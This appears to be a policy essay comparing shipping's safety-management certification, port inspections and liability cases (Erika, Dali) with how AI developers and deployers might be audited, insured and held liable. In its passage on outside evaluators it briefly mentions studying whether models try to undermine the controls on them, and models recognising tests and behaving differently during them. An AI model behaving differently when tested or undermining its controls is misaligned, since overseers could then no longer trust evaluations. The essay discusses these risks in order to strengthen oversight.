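| ISM deficiencies | 3,100 | 1,372 | 827 | 923 | 1,190 |
| Of these, under the code for "multiple elements" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 382 | 449 |
| Detentions with ISM deficiencies | 577 | 313 | 212 | 329 | 447 |
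| Share of affected inspections that led to detention | 24.8% | 25.2% | 26.8% | 36.2% | 37.6% |

Part of the fall is probably because ships got better, since deficiencies of all kinds fell by 20% over the same period. But ISM deficiencies fell by 62%, and inspectors detained almost as many ships in 2023 as in 2013 (1,334 compared with 1,395).

Some of the fall may come from a change in how inspectors count deficiencies. In 2013 they recorded about four ISM deficiencies for every three ships that had any, and in 2023 they recorded exactly one for each such ship. In 2022 they started using a single entry for ships that fail several parts of the ISM Code, so one entry may now cover what used to be two or three. The change in counting can't be the main explanation, because the number of inspections that found any ISM deficiency had already fallen by almost half by 2019. Either safety management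 improved a great deal between 2013 and 2019 or inspectors became less likely to record its failures, and the totals alone don't show which.

The share of ships detained stayed between 23% and 27% until 2021, then jumped in the year the new code appeared. Inspectors may have stopped recording milder cases. Suppose they find 1,000 ships with poor safety management and detain the worst 250, or 25%. If they stop recording 350 of the milder cases, the same 250 detentions will be 38% of the 650 recorded cases, even though the ships are just as safe as before. But detentions for all reasons also rose, from 2.3% of inspections in 2021 to 4.3% in 2023. Ships may have come out of the pandemic in worse condition, or inspectors may have become stricter.

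The numbers of inspections and deficiencies under the Paris MoU, the equivalent agreement for Europe and the North Atlantic, followed a similar trend up to 2022.

Port inspectors told the panel that they often read a ship's records without checking that anyone did the work, because the ship may be leaving in six hours with a tired crew. An inspector who detains a ship for a broken lifeboat engine can come back and watch the engine start, but one who detains a ship for bad management gets a document saying that an outside audit has taken place, and has to trust it. Interviewees in one group also said that inspectors in some countries use detention to extract bribes. Two earlier studies, one covering 125,259 inspections, found that countries inspect inconsistently but that port inspections still make shipping safer.

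### Fewer wrecks, slightly more accidents

Thirty years ago, the world lost about 200 ships a year, counting only those over 100 tons. In 2023 it lost 26, a record low. Reported casualties, which include engine failures, collisions, groundings and fires, rose about 6%, from 2,773 in 2014 to 2,951 in 2023. People could therefore use these figures to argue either for or against the Code.

Neither pair isolates the effect of the Code. Over the same thirty years, ships gained satellite navigation, better weather forecasts and stronger construction rules, all of which should have reduced losses. The casualty figures also depend on the number of ships. If the fleet grew by 10% between 2014 and 2023, casualties per ship fell by about 3%. The figures depend on how willing people are to report accidents, too. Herdzik points out that Europe's accident databases are much fuller than others, which makes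 European waters look more dangerous than they are. The Code requires crews to report accidents, so if it works, reported accidents could rise while actual accidents fall.

The Code applied to tankers and bulk carriers four years before most other cargo ships, so a better test would compare how losses changed in the two groups between 1998 and 2002. The comparison would need to allow for other rules that affected only tankers. Most of the research that IMO's panel reviewed was inconclusive about the Code's specific benefits, but most of the groups it interviewed said the Code had raised safety standards.

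### Paper compliance

The clearest evidence that inspectors miss violations comes from a campaign on seafarers' hours of work and rest. In such campaigns, port authorities agree to focus on one subject for a few months. Inspectors in this one found at least 90% compliance with the rules, but a separate survey of 4,860 seafarers put compliance between 11.7% and 16.1%.

Survey bias can hardly account for such a wide gap, even though seafarers with a grievance are probably more likely to respond and may count breaches that an inspector would overlook. A simpler explanation is that the inspectors were reading false records. In the panel's own survey, 14 seafarers mentioned falsified records without being asked about them, and one described using "all tricks" to keep recorded hours within the limits.

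Herdzik, who teaches at Gdynia Maritime University in Poland, describes similar practices in safety management generally. He says companies stage activity for auditors, such as fictitious training and artificial messages between ship and shore. Technical managers also press chief engineers to report inspections that never happened, because a good maintenance record reduces the cost of later repairs. He calls staged activity "fairly common", but his evidence comes partly from his own observations and conversations with ship's engineers, so it can't establish how common the practice is.

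AI agents may make this problem both better and worse. Software can log every refund automatically, and such a log is harder to fake than a handwritten timesheet. But if an employee approves everything without looking, the log will still show perfect supervision, just as the ship's log showed a working alarm. An auditor would learn more by adding a few obviously wrong refunds to the queue and checking whether the employee stops them.

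### The owner pays the auditor

Shipowners pay the recognized organizations that audit them. The same organization may also certify the ship's structure and, according to one port inspector, may have helped develop the safety management system it is auditing. Nearly every group the panel interviewed saw a risk of a conflict of interest, though a few said they had not experienced one.

One company told the panel that auditors "almost don't want to tell us that we are not complying", because they fear the company will move its ships to another flag. The company had seen ships and offices pass a flag state audit with no findings, then get 20 findings from a port inspector or an oil company within weeks. Flag states have a similar reason to be lenient, since they earn fees from the ships on their registers. Several groups described owners looking for the flag that would let them sail with the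 smallest crew.

Flag states are supposed to supervise the organizations that work for them. One organization said this supervision ranges from annual visits "to nothing at all". The panel wanted stricter supervision, fixed times for audits, and a requirement that auditors watch the crew carry out an emergency drill.

The leading classification societies formed an association with common standards, IACS, to stop owners from switching to friendlier societies, and Herdzik thinks it partly worked. But the standards evidently haven't made audit results consistent. All the organizations in the panel's audit data belong to IACS, including the one that found problems in 9% of its audits and the one that found them in nearly half.

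### The Erika

A well-known failure of ship certification was the tanker Erika, which broke in two in a storm off Brittany on 12 December 1999 while carrying about 31,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Rescuers saved all 26 crew, but around 20,000 tonnes of oil escaped and polluted some 400 kilometres of French coast.

The tanker Erika's papers were in order when it sank. The ship was 24 years old and flew the Maltese flag. Giuseppe Savarese controlled the company that owned it, the Italian firm Panship managed it, and the French oil company Total had chartered it for the voyage. The Italian classification society RINA had taken over its certification from another society in 1998. Tankers had needed ISM certificates since July of that year.

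In January 2008 a criminal court in Paris found that the ship had broken up because of corrosion caused by poor maintenance. It convicted Savarese, Panship's head Antonio Pollara, RINA and Total of causing the pollution, and acquitted the captain. The court held that RINA had renewed the ship's certificate in haste and under commercial pressure, and that Total had carelessly applied its own procedure for vetting tankers. It fined RINA and Total €375,000 each and Savarese and Pollara €75,000 each, and awarded €192 million in damages.

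RINA argued that it shared Malta's immunity from foreign courts because it had acted on Malta's behalf, but the French courts rejected this. In 2010 an appeal court upheld the convictions and raised the damages to about €200 million, but ruled that Total was not liable for them. France's highest court restored Total's liability in September 2012, almost thirteen years after the ship sank. By then the European Union had tightened port inspections and its supervision of classification societies, and brought forward the deadline for retiring single-hull tankers.

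Under the ISM Code, one Company would be responsible, but the court held the owner, the manager, the certifier and the customer responsible. Several of them were supposed to check the others. If three inspectors each miss a dangerous ship 30% of the time and work independently, all three will miss it less than 3% of the time, but if two of them accept the first one's certificate, the ship will get through 30% of the time. The same would happen if a retailer, its insurer and a regulator all relied on one auditor's report about a model.

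### Why oil companies inspect tankers themselves

Oil companies began sharing their own tanker inspection reports in 1993, before the Code was mandatory. In 2004 they added the Tanker Management and Self-Assessment scheme, in which the firms that run tankers rate their own safety management. According to the research that IMO's panel reviewed, oil companies wanted the scheme partly because they had little confidence in the Code's certificates. They thought the Code's requirement for continuous improvement was too weak in practice, and that shipping companies mostly waited for something to go wrong before they acted.

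An oil company has good reasons to inspect a ship closely. It can refuse to hire the ship, and the public will blame it if the ship sinks and its oil reaches the beach. All it gains from passing a bad ship is a cheaper or quicker voyage. The Erika shows that this temptation is real, since Total's own vetting did not stop it from using the ship.

The panel found evidence that customer pressure leads some shipping companies to exceed legal requirements. But many ships carry goods for customers who never ask about safety management. More inspections also add to the crew's work, and 16 seafarers in the survey complained about the burden of audits and inspections.

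Large buyers of AI could do something similar. Fortune (2026) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who has founded a nonprofit to promote AI audits, thinks big businesses may demand audits of the models they buy. A bank that spends $50 million a year with a developer could probably insist on one. A small shop could not, but it would benefit from the bank's audit if the results were public and the developer gave both customers the same model. If the bank kept the results private, the developer might give it a safer version than the shop's.

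### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, two of the largest AI developers gave outsiders internal access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that six people would work there and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

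METR has since published two reviews of Anthropic, based on very different access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement and saw only the company's internal report. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but did neither. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend) as low. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they found the company's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment.

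METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had much better access this time, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that there were redactions and describe which evidence it could not discuss. The review therefore discloses more about its omissions than a ship's certificate, which doesn't record what the auditor left out, but readers still have to trust METR for much of the review.

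OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On 16 November, the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but concluded that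 the pilot does not fulfil Altman's promise.

Apollo's agreement includes a useful term that lets it explain publicly what limits it worked under. If a ship's auditor had to state that the visit lasted three hours and included no emergency drill, a port inspector would know how much to trust the certificate.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued in September that this kind of access is necessary. It pointed out that outsiders used to test only the finished model, shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the intrusion into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. The ISM Code has separate certificates for ship and Company for much the same reason.

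Apollo also warns that a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it (evaluation awareness). Ships' crews similarly tidy their records before an audit. But an inspector can question a seafarer in private, whereas a model that has recognised one test may well recognise the follow-up questions too.

### Who should choose the verifier

So far, these arrangements are voluntary. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed "independent verification organizations". These organizations would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal officials. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supported the bill, arguing that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether its planes are ready to fly and that drug companies don't have the final say on their own trials.

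The developer would usually choose and pay its own verifier. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from AI Frontiers, argues that this gives verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. The essay makes the same criticism of several state proposals, including Connecticut's new pilot scheme. Under that scheme, the state may approve up to five verifiers whose certificates would help a company in court. California's version, which would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, failed this year.

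Experience in shipping supports this criticism. Classification societies have technical expertise, government authorisation and a reputation to protect, yet the French court found that one of them had given in to commercial pressure. AI verifiers may be under even more pressure. There are thousands of shipowners but only a handful of leading AI developers, so a verifier that loses one developer may lose a third of its income.

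The essay's own solution is compulsory liability insurance. A simpler change would be to let a regulator assign the verifiers and pay them from a fee on developers. If one of ten licensed verifiers is lenient, a developer that can choose will probably find it, but random assignment would give the developer only a one in ten chance of getting it. The developer could no longer pick the verifier that knows its systems best, which matters in such a small field. The regulator could reduce this problem by assigning each verifier for several years.

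Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it also acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. Accenture helps businesses deploy AI, so it knows how they use models in practice, but it also has a commercial interest in keeping them using AI. A classification society that helps write a safety management system and then audits it is in a similar position.

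Someone also has to supervise the verifiers. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and campaign groups, recommends public registers, regular competence tests, and a complaints process with published results. These measures would make it easier to remove a bad verifier, but a developer could still prefer a lenient one that had done nothing clearly wrong.

### Checks on deployers

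All these evaluators examine the developer, much as if ship inspectors looked more closely at the shipyard than at the ship. They might find that a model ignores instructions under pressure, but they won't visit a retailer to see whether anyone checks the refunds its AI agent issues.

Some deployers already face outside checks. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, and to publish a summary of the results. The rule covers many recruitment agents, but the audit tests only for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, so an employer could pass it with nobody supervising the agent.

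The closest AI equivalent of a Document of Compliance is probably a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard for businesses that develop or use AI. An outside body checks whether the business has policies, assesses risks and reviews its own performance. The certificate is voluntary, and the business chooses and pays the certifier, so it has the same weakness as a shipowner's certificate that no port inspector checks.

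A business can also commission a test of the agent itself. According to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, some assurance firms employ specialists such as hiring managers or insurance adjusters to judge whether a system would perform reliably in their field. Such a test is more useful to a deployer than a general report on the model, but it may reveal little about how the business supervises the agent.

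A regulator could test refund agents without much of the paperwork by posing as a customer, buying goods and trying to return them. This would probably be simpler than inspecting a ship in port. If an agent wrongly refuses 5% of valid returns, 60 such tests have about a 95% chance of producing at least one wrongful refusal. The retailer couldn't prepare for the tests, and the agent would have little chance of detecting them because the requests would look ordinary. The method wouldn't work for rare disasters or for agents that never deal with the public. Those cases would still need an auditor with access to the logs.

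## Do courts and insurers correct a bad division of duties?

Courts and insurers can make up for a poor division of safety duties, but in shipping they do so slowly and leave some victims out. After an accident, a court can examine what each company did, even if an inspector missed that the ship was badly run. Insurers pay most of the claims, so they have a reason to refuse cover until an owner fixes a known fault. The law on AI agents has had much less time to develop than shipping law.

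### Unseaworthy with valid certificates

Many contracts to carry goods by sea follow the Hague-Visby Rules, an international agreement that requires the carrier to take proper care to make the ship seaworthy before each voyage. A seaworthy ship needs a sound hull, a competent crew, working equipment and usable instructions. A cargo owner can therefore use poor safety management as proof that a ship was unseaworthy, even if its certificates were in order.

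The best-known English example is the Eurasian Dream, a car carrier that caught fire in the port of Sharjah in July 1998 while dockers were refuelling and jump-starting vehicles on board. The crew failed to contain the fire. In 2002 Mr Justice Cresswell ruled that the ship had been unseaworthy because the master and crew knew too little about the dangers of carrying cars and the ship's firefighting system, and the equipment and manuals were inadequate. The ISM Code became mandatory for car carriers only in 2002. It has since made such cases easier to prove, because it requires a Company to write down what its crew should know, and the cargo owner's lawyers can ask to see the documents.

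A carrier also cannot avoid liability by hiring someone else to take care. In the Muncaster Castle case of 1961, a fitter at a reputable repair yard left some nuts loose, and seawater got into the cargo. Britain's highest court held the carrier liable even though the carrier had chosen the yard sensibly. A carrier is not liable, however, for mistakes the shipbuilder made before the owner took over the ship, unless a reasonable inspection would have found them.

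Something similar could work for AI agents. A retailer would be responsible for the contractor who wrote its refund agent's prompts, but not for a hidden flaw in the model. That seems fair to the retailer, but a person injured by such a flaw would have nobody to sue unless the law also allowed a claim against the developer.

### The shipowner's cap

Shipowners also have a long-standing right to limit their liability. Many countries follow a 1976 convention that sets the limit by the ship's tonnage. The United States uses its Limitation of Liability Act of 1851, which sets the limit at the ship's value after the accident plus its earnings from the voyage, with an extra amount for deaths and injuries on seagoing ships. This limit falls as the damage to the ship increases. After the Titanic sank, its owner asked the American courts to limit its liability to about $92,000, the value of the recovered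 lifeboats plus the money from fares and freight.

An American owner loses this right if the fault behind the accident was within its "privity or knowledge". For a company, this generally means that its senior managers knew about the fault or should have found it. The convention's test is much harder to meet, because the victim has to prove that the owner itself intended the loss, or was reckless and knew that such a loss would probably follow.

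A rule that depends on what directors know gives them a reason not to ask questions. Ramakrishnan raises a similar worry about AI developers that avoid investigating risks. The ISM Code weakens directors' incentive to stay uninformed. They can't say they didn't know about a fault if the designated person reported it to them. If nobody reported it, a court may ask why the reporting system failed.

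### The Dali

The Dali, a container ship registered in Singapore, belonged to Grace Ocean. Synergy Marine managed it and supplied the crew, and Hyundai Heavy Industries had built it. Early on 26 March 2024, the ship lost power while leaving Baltimore and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six men who were repairing the road.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the accident began with a loose wire. During construction at Hyundai's yard, someone had pushed a label sleeve too far along the wire, so the wire's tip didn't fit properly into its connector. When the wire came loose, a breaker opened and cut the power to the lights, the steering and the pump that cooled the main engine. Cooling pressure fell, and the engine shut down automatically, as it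 had originally been configured to do. The crew had six seconds to cancel the shutdown while many alarms were sounding.

An electrician restored the power after 58 seconds. It would have taken about 10 seconds if the crew had set the breakers to automatic, but Synergy had no rule about how to set them. The power soon failed again because the pump supplying fuel to two of the generators didn't restart by itself. It was a flushing pump, meant for cleaning pipes, and the crew had been using it in place of the proper pumps for at least seven months. With the proper pumps, the second blackout probably wouldn't have happened.

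Synergy's experts ashore were in touch with the ship at least once a day, and its managers inspected the ship for a week or more at a time. They told investigators they hadn't known about the flushing pump. The NTSB found the same practice on at least one other Synergy ship and concluded that the company's oversight was inadequate. The designated person and the safety management system had not revealed the problem.

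Responsibility for the wire is harder to divide. Hyundai's yard fitted the label, but Synergy's crew had completed a switchboard inspection three days before the accident. The ship had thousands of such connections, too many to check by hand, though a thermal camera might have found the hot spot at the bad one. Hyundai also built the ship with the automatic engine shutdown, which met the classification rules then in force, but an operator could have changed the setting at any time. A flawed AI model in a carelessly arranged deployment raises much the same problem, since either company could have prevented some of the harm.

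Maryland's own transport authority also contributed by never assessing how vulnerable the bridge was to a collision with a ship. The NTSB calculated that the risk of collapse was almost 30 times the threshold in national guidelines.

### Who paid for the bridge

Soon after the accident, Grace Ocean and Synergy asked a federal court to limit their combined liability to about $43.7 million. That is about 1% of the expected cost of replacing the bridge, which is $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion.

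The companies ended up paying far more than the proposed limit. In October 2024 they agreed to pay the federal government about $102 million for clearing the channel, while denying liability, according to ABC News' *Ship owner in Baltimore bridge collapse agrees to pay $102 million*. On 12 May 2026 Maryland finalised a settlement with them of $2.25 billion, over 50 times the proposed limit. Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026) explains that the state had examined the companies' resources, including their insurance, and considered this the most it could recover. Later that month the companies settled the remaining claims over the deaths for undisclosed sums. The judge postponed the trial on the day it was due to start, Newsday (2026) reported.

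The companies settled the largest claims before the court ruled on whether the 1851 Act's limit applied. They would hardly have paid Maryland $2.25 billion if they had been confident that it did. The companies' risk of losing the limit probably helped Maryland more than the Act hurt it, though a claimant without a state's lawyers might have had to accept much less.

Some victims of the Baltimore bridge collapse will get nothing. On 25 August 2026 the judge dismissed most of the remaining claims for purely economic losses, relying on *Robins Dry Dock*, a 1927 Supreme Court decision that generally prevents people from recovering money they lost because of damage to somebody else's property. *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy* (Simpson, 2026) lists dockworkers and sugar, energy and publishing firms among those who lost. Baltimore can continue its claim over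 a water main under the river because it says it owns the main. By the time of the ruling, all but 10 of the original 54 claims had been settled or dropped, according to The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims*.

The same kind of rule would stop many customers from suing a developer in negligence over a faulty refund agent. Adding more companies to the case doesn't help if the law doesn't allow a claim for that kind of loss.

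### The charges and the builder

Prosecutors have focused on the ship's manager. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Foreign Operators and Technical Superintendent of M/V Dali Indicted* describes charges against two Synergy companies and Radhakrishnan Karthik Nair, the superintendent who oversaw the ship from shore. The charges include conspiracy, misconduct causing death, failing to report a hazardous condition and obstructing the accident investigation. Grace Ocean faces no charges.

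Prosecutors allege that Nair lied when he told investigators he didn't know about the flushing pump. If they are right, the problem was more that somebody ashore knew and did nothing than that the information failed to reach the shore. A manager's knowledge can also defeat a claim to limited liability, so the criminal case may reveal something the civil settlements left unresolved.

Husch Blackwell's *Chief Engineer Admits to a Criminal Violation* reports that the ship's chief engineer admitted in June to failing to report a hazardous condition, under an agreement that defers his prosecution. WCBM's *Key Bridge collapse* (2026) reported that the two Synergy companies pleaded not guilty in July, and a later WCBM report gives October 2027 as the trial date. A court could fine Synergy up to twice the loss for each serious offence. The alleged loss is at least $5 billion, so the theoretical maximum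 is $10 billion or more per offence, though actual sentences are usually far lower.

The dispute over Hyundai's role has barely started. Grace Ocean and Synergy sued Hyundai, the ship's builder, in Pennsylvania in July 2025, alleging that the switchboard was defective. Hyundai blamed the operator for taking shortcuts and neglecting maintenance, according to The Waterways Journal. On 3 August 2026 the judge dismissed the case because another court would be more suitable, without deciding whether the ship was defective. A contract from 2016, when Grace Ocean took over the ship, sends disputes to arbitration in London, and the judge held that it also bound Synergy, as The Maritime Executive's *US Court Says Dali Lawsuit Against Hyundai Should Be Heard Elsewhere* explains. The two companies have asked an appeal court to revive the case, according to Law360's *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck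 Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told*. Maryland also intends to pursue Hyundai.

| Party | Part in the accident | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grace Ocean (owner) | Altered the fuel system in 2020 in a way that allowed use of the flushing pump | Settled most claims; not charged |
| Synergy (manager) | Failed to stop use of the flushing pump | Settled most claims; denies criminal charges |
| Hyundai (builder) | Fitted the label and supplied the engine shutdown | No ruling on fault |
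| Maryland's transport authority | Did not assess the bridge's vulnerability | The state received $2.25 billion |

More than two and a half years after the accident, the owner and manager have paid, but the builder has not. An AI deployer that compensates its customers and then tries to recover the money from a foreign developer could wait just as long.

The prospect of huge claims didn't lead to a quick fix either. Transport Topics' *NTSB Finds 2 Blackouts Disabled Ship That Hit Key Bridge* reports that in November 2025, 20 months after the accident, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy complained that Synergy still hadn't changed its policies to forbid this use of the flushing pump. A Synergy manager had told the crews of the ships he oversaw to stop, but the company hadn't extended that instruction to its whole fleet. Companies sometimes fear that fixing a problem will look like admitting fault,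 although American courts generally don't allow later fixes as proof of earlier fault.

### Blaming the AI, the customer or the vendor

Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. In 2024 the airline suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, a defence that no shipowner has. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

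California has since ruled out a similar defence by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that its conduct didn't cause the harm or that somebody else was more at fault, so the developer and the deployer can still blame each other.

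In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in the federal court in San Francisco, a job applicant sued a recruitment software company rather than the employers that used its software. Derek Mobley says those employers rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the claim that Workday was the employers' "agent", the legal term for somebody who acts on another's behalf, because the employers had allegedly handed the job of rejecting candidates to Workday's software. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

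If Mobley's theory succeeds, a vendor that makes decisions for an employer will take on some of the employer's legal duties, and the employer will keep all of its own. That makes sense for a vendor of a finished recruitment product, but it is harder to extend to a company that sells access to a general-purpose model and doesn't know that a customer is using it to reject job applicants.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the death of her teenage son, who had used the company's chatbots heavily. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her pursue product liability claims against both the chatbot company and Google, as the alleged supplier of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

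### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is clearer on the component question. It treats software, including cloud software, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

Suppose an AI agent that controls a home's heating makes an error and starts a fire. The homeowner could claim against the maker of the heating system. If the maker had built in a defective model that made the whole system defective, the homeowner could also claim against the model's developer. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished system or from the maker's instructions to the developer.

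The directive also addresses other problems that make AI claims difficult. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A manufacturer that still controls its product through updates can be liable for a defect that an update introduces. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer too, which might include a business that fine-tunes an open-weight model. A manufacturer that uses free software that nobody supplied commercially can be liable for a defect in that software, but the volunteers who wrote it are not.

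Ordinary deployers mostly fall outside these rules unless they also build or modify the product. Most losses that business agents cause also fall outside them, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. A shopper whose refund the agent wrongly refused would still have to rely on consumer law, which holds the shop responsible.

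### Dividing a $10 million loss

Even when a court finds both companies at fault, the victims may not recover all of their losses. Suppose an agent causes $10 million of harm, and a court puts 60% of the fault on the developer and 40% on the deployer. The developer has plenty of money, but the deployer can pay only $1 million.

Under several liability, each company owes only its own share of the damages. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from either company, which may then seek reimbursement for the other's share.

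| Rule | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several | $6 million | $1 million | $7 million |
| Joint and several | $9 million | $1 million | $10 million |

The deployer owes $4 million under both rules, but $3 million of that goes unpaid. Several liability leaves the victim with this loss, while joint and several liability makes the developer cover it. That is hard on the developer, but easier to defend than leaving the loss with someone who did nothing wrong.

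The EU's directive makes companies jointly and severally liable when more than one is liable under it. American states differ, and some mix the two rules. In California, defendants in an ordinary negligence case are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only severally liable for losses such as pain and suffering. If $7 million of the harm were economic and $3 million were not, the developer would owe up to $7 million plus 60% of $3 million, or $8.8 million. Adding the deployer's $1 million, the victim could recover up to $9.8 million.

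Joint and several liability also gives the developer a reason to ask risky customers for proof of insurance beforehand, because the developer may have to pay a customer's share of the damages if the customer has no money. If the deployer in this example had $4 million of cover, the developer would pay $6 million under either rule. But developers might refuse to serve small businesses that can't afford the insurance.

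None of this helps if the developer is bankrupt or out of reach, because the victim then gets $1 million under both rules.

### How shipowners' insurers set conditions

Most shipowners insure their liability to others through protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which are mutual insurers owned by the shipowners they cover. If claims exceed premiums, a club can ask its members for more money, so careful owners have a direct interest in keeping careless ones out.

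Clubs usually require a ship to stay in class with an approved classification society and to hold valid ISM certificates. They can send a surveyor to inspect an older ship or one with a poor record, and can restrict or withdraw cover until the owner makes repairs. They also exclude wilful misconduct. In English law, the Marine Insurance Act 1906 also lets an insurer refuse a claim if the policy covers a fixed period, the owner knowingly sent an unseaworthy ship to sea, and the ship's condition caused the loss.

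This gives the clubs, which are mutual insurers, some of the powers of a regulator, and they can act before an accident. But they depend partly on the certificates whose weaknesses the audit figures show. They also learn from accidents. In December 2024, nine months after the Dali hit the bridge, the American Club advised its members to consider thermal cameras, as the NTSB noted.

Twelve of the clubs, which together insure about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, can pay very large claims because they share those above a certain size and jointly buy reinsurance. Their cover for a single accident was about $3.1 billion when the Dali hit the bridge. This cover made Maryland's $2.25 billion settlement possible, since a company whose main asset is one damaged ship could not have paid that much.

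Under the traditional "pay to be paid" rule, however, a club reimburses a shipowner only after the owner has paid the claim. If the owner goes bankrupt first, the victim may get nothing. International conventions on oil pollution and wreck removal avoid this by making insurance compulsory and letting victims claim directly from the insurer. A law that required deployers of high-risk agents to carry insurance would need to give victims a similar right, or the policy might protect only the deployer.

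### AI exclusions and new policies

Some insurers are excluding AI from ordinary policies. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude claims arising from generative AI in general liability policies by using standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms. The insurer WR Berkley drew up a broader exclusion for policies covering directors and professional mistakes. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that WR Berkley, Great American and AIG had asked regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its own at that time.

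Other firms sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian firm that sells policies backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, assesses a model's performance before insuring it and can cover losses if performance later falls well below the assessed level. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, has written a safety standard for agents and combines insurance with testing against that standard. Its approach is the closest of the three to a P&I club's, because the business has to meet conditions on how it runs the agent.

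These products cover very different losses:

| Policy | What it usually covers | A refund agent that overpays by $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, property damage and some claims such as defamation | Not covered, with or without an AI exclusion |
| Professional liability | Clients' financial losses from mistakes in a service | Probably not, because the retailer itself lost the money |
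| AI performance cover | Losses when a system falls below an agreed standard | Perhaps, if the error rate passed the agreed level |
| Agent policy tied to testing | Specified failures of a tested agent | Perhaps, if the policy includes mistaken payments |

A business may believe its insurance covers its agent when it doesn't. Policy exclusions matter most for agents that could injure people or damage property, because a general liability policy would otherwise cover those losses. For an agent that issues refunds, a daily spending limit may protect the business more than insurance would.

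Insurers have good reason to worry about flaws in shared models. Suppose an insurer sells each of 1,000 shops $1 million of cover for $15,000 a year. It collects $15 million, which is enough if about ten shops make a full claim. If one flaw leads every shop to make a full claim, the insurer owes $1 billion, almost 67 years of premiums.

An insurer can limit this risk by capping its total exposure to any one model, or by charging less to shops with strong safeguards of their own, but it can't repair the model. To do more, it would need information from the developer, such as a list of known faults and notice of updates. It would have more bargaining power than a single shop to demand this information.

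### Claims that come too late or cost too much

Critics object that liability comes after the damage. The families of the men on the bridge waited more than two years for their settlements, and no payment could undo the deaths. If an AI agent did something irreversible on a large scale, a lawsuit would be a poor remedy. Supporters can reply that companies take care in advance because they expect to be sued, and that insurers can require precautions before anything goes wrong. The Dali case only partly supports this reply. Grace Ocean and Synergy knew about the risk of lawsuits and had insurance, yet the crew used the wrong pump for months. A direct duty to use the proper pumps, and checks that the crew did so, would have been more useful than the threat of a claim.

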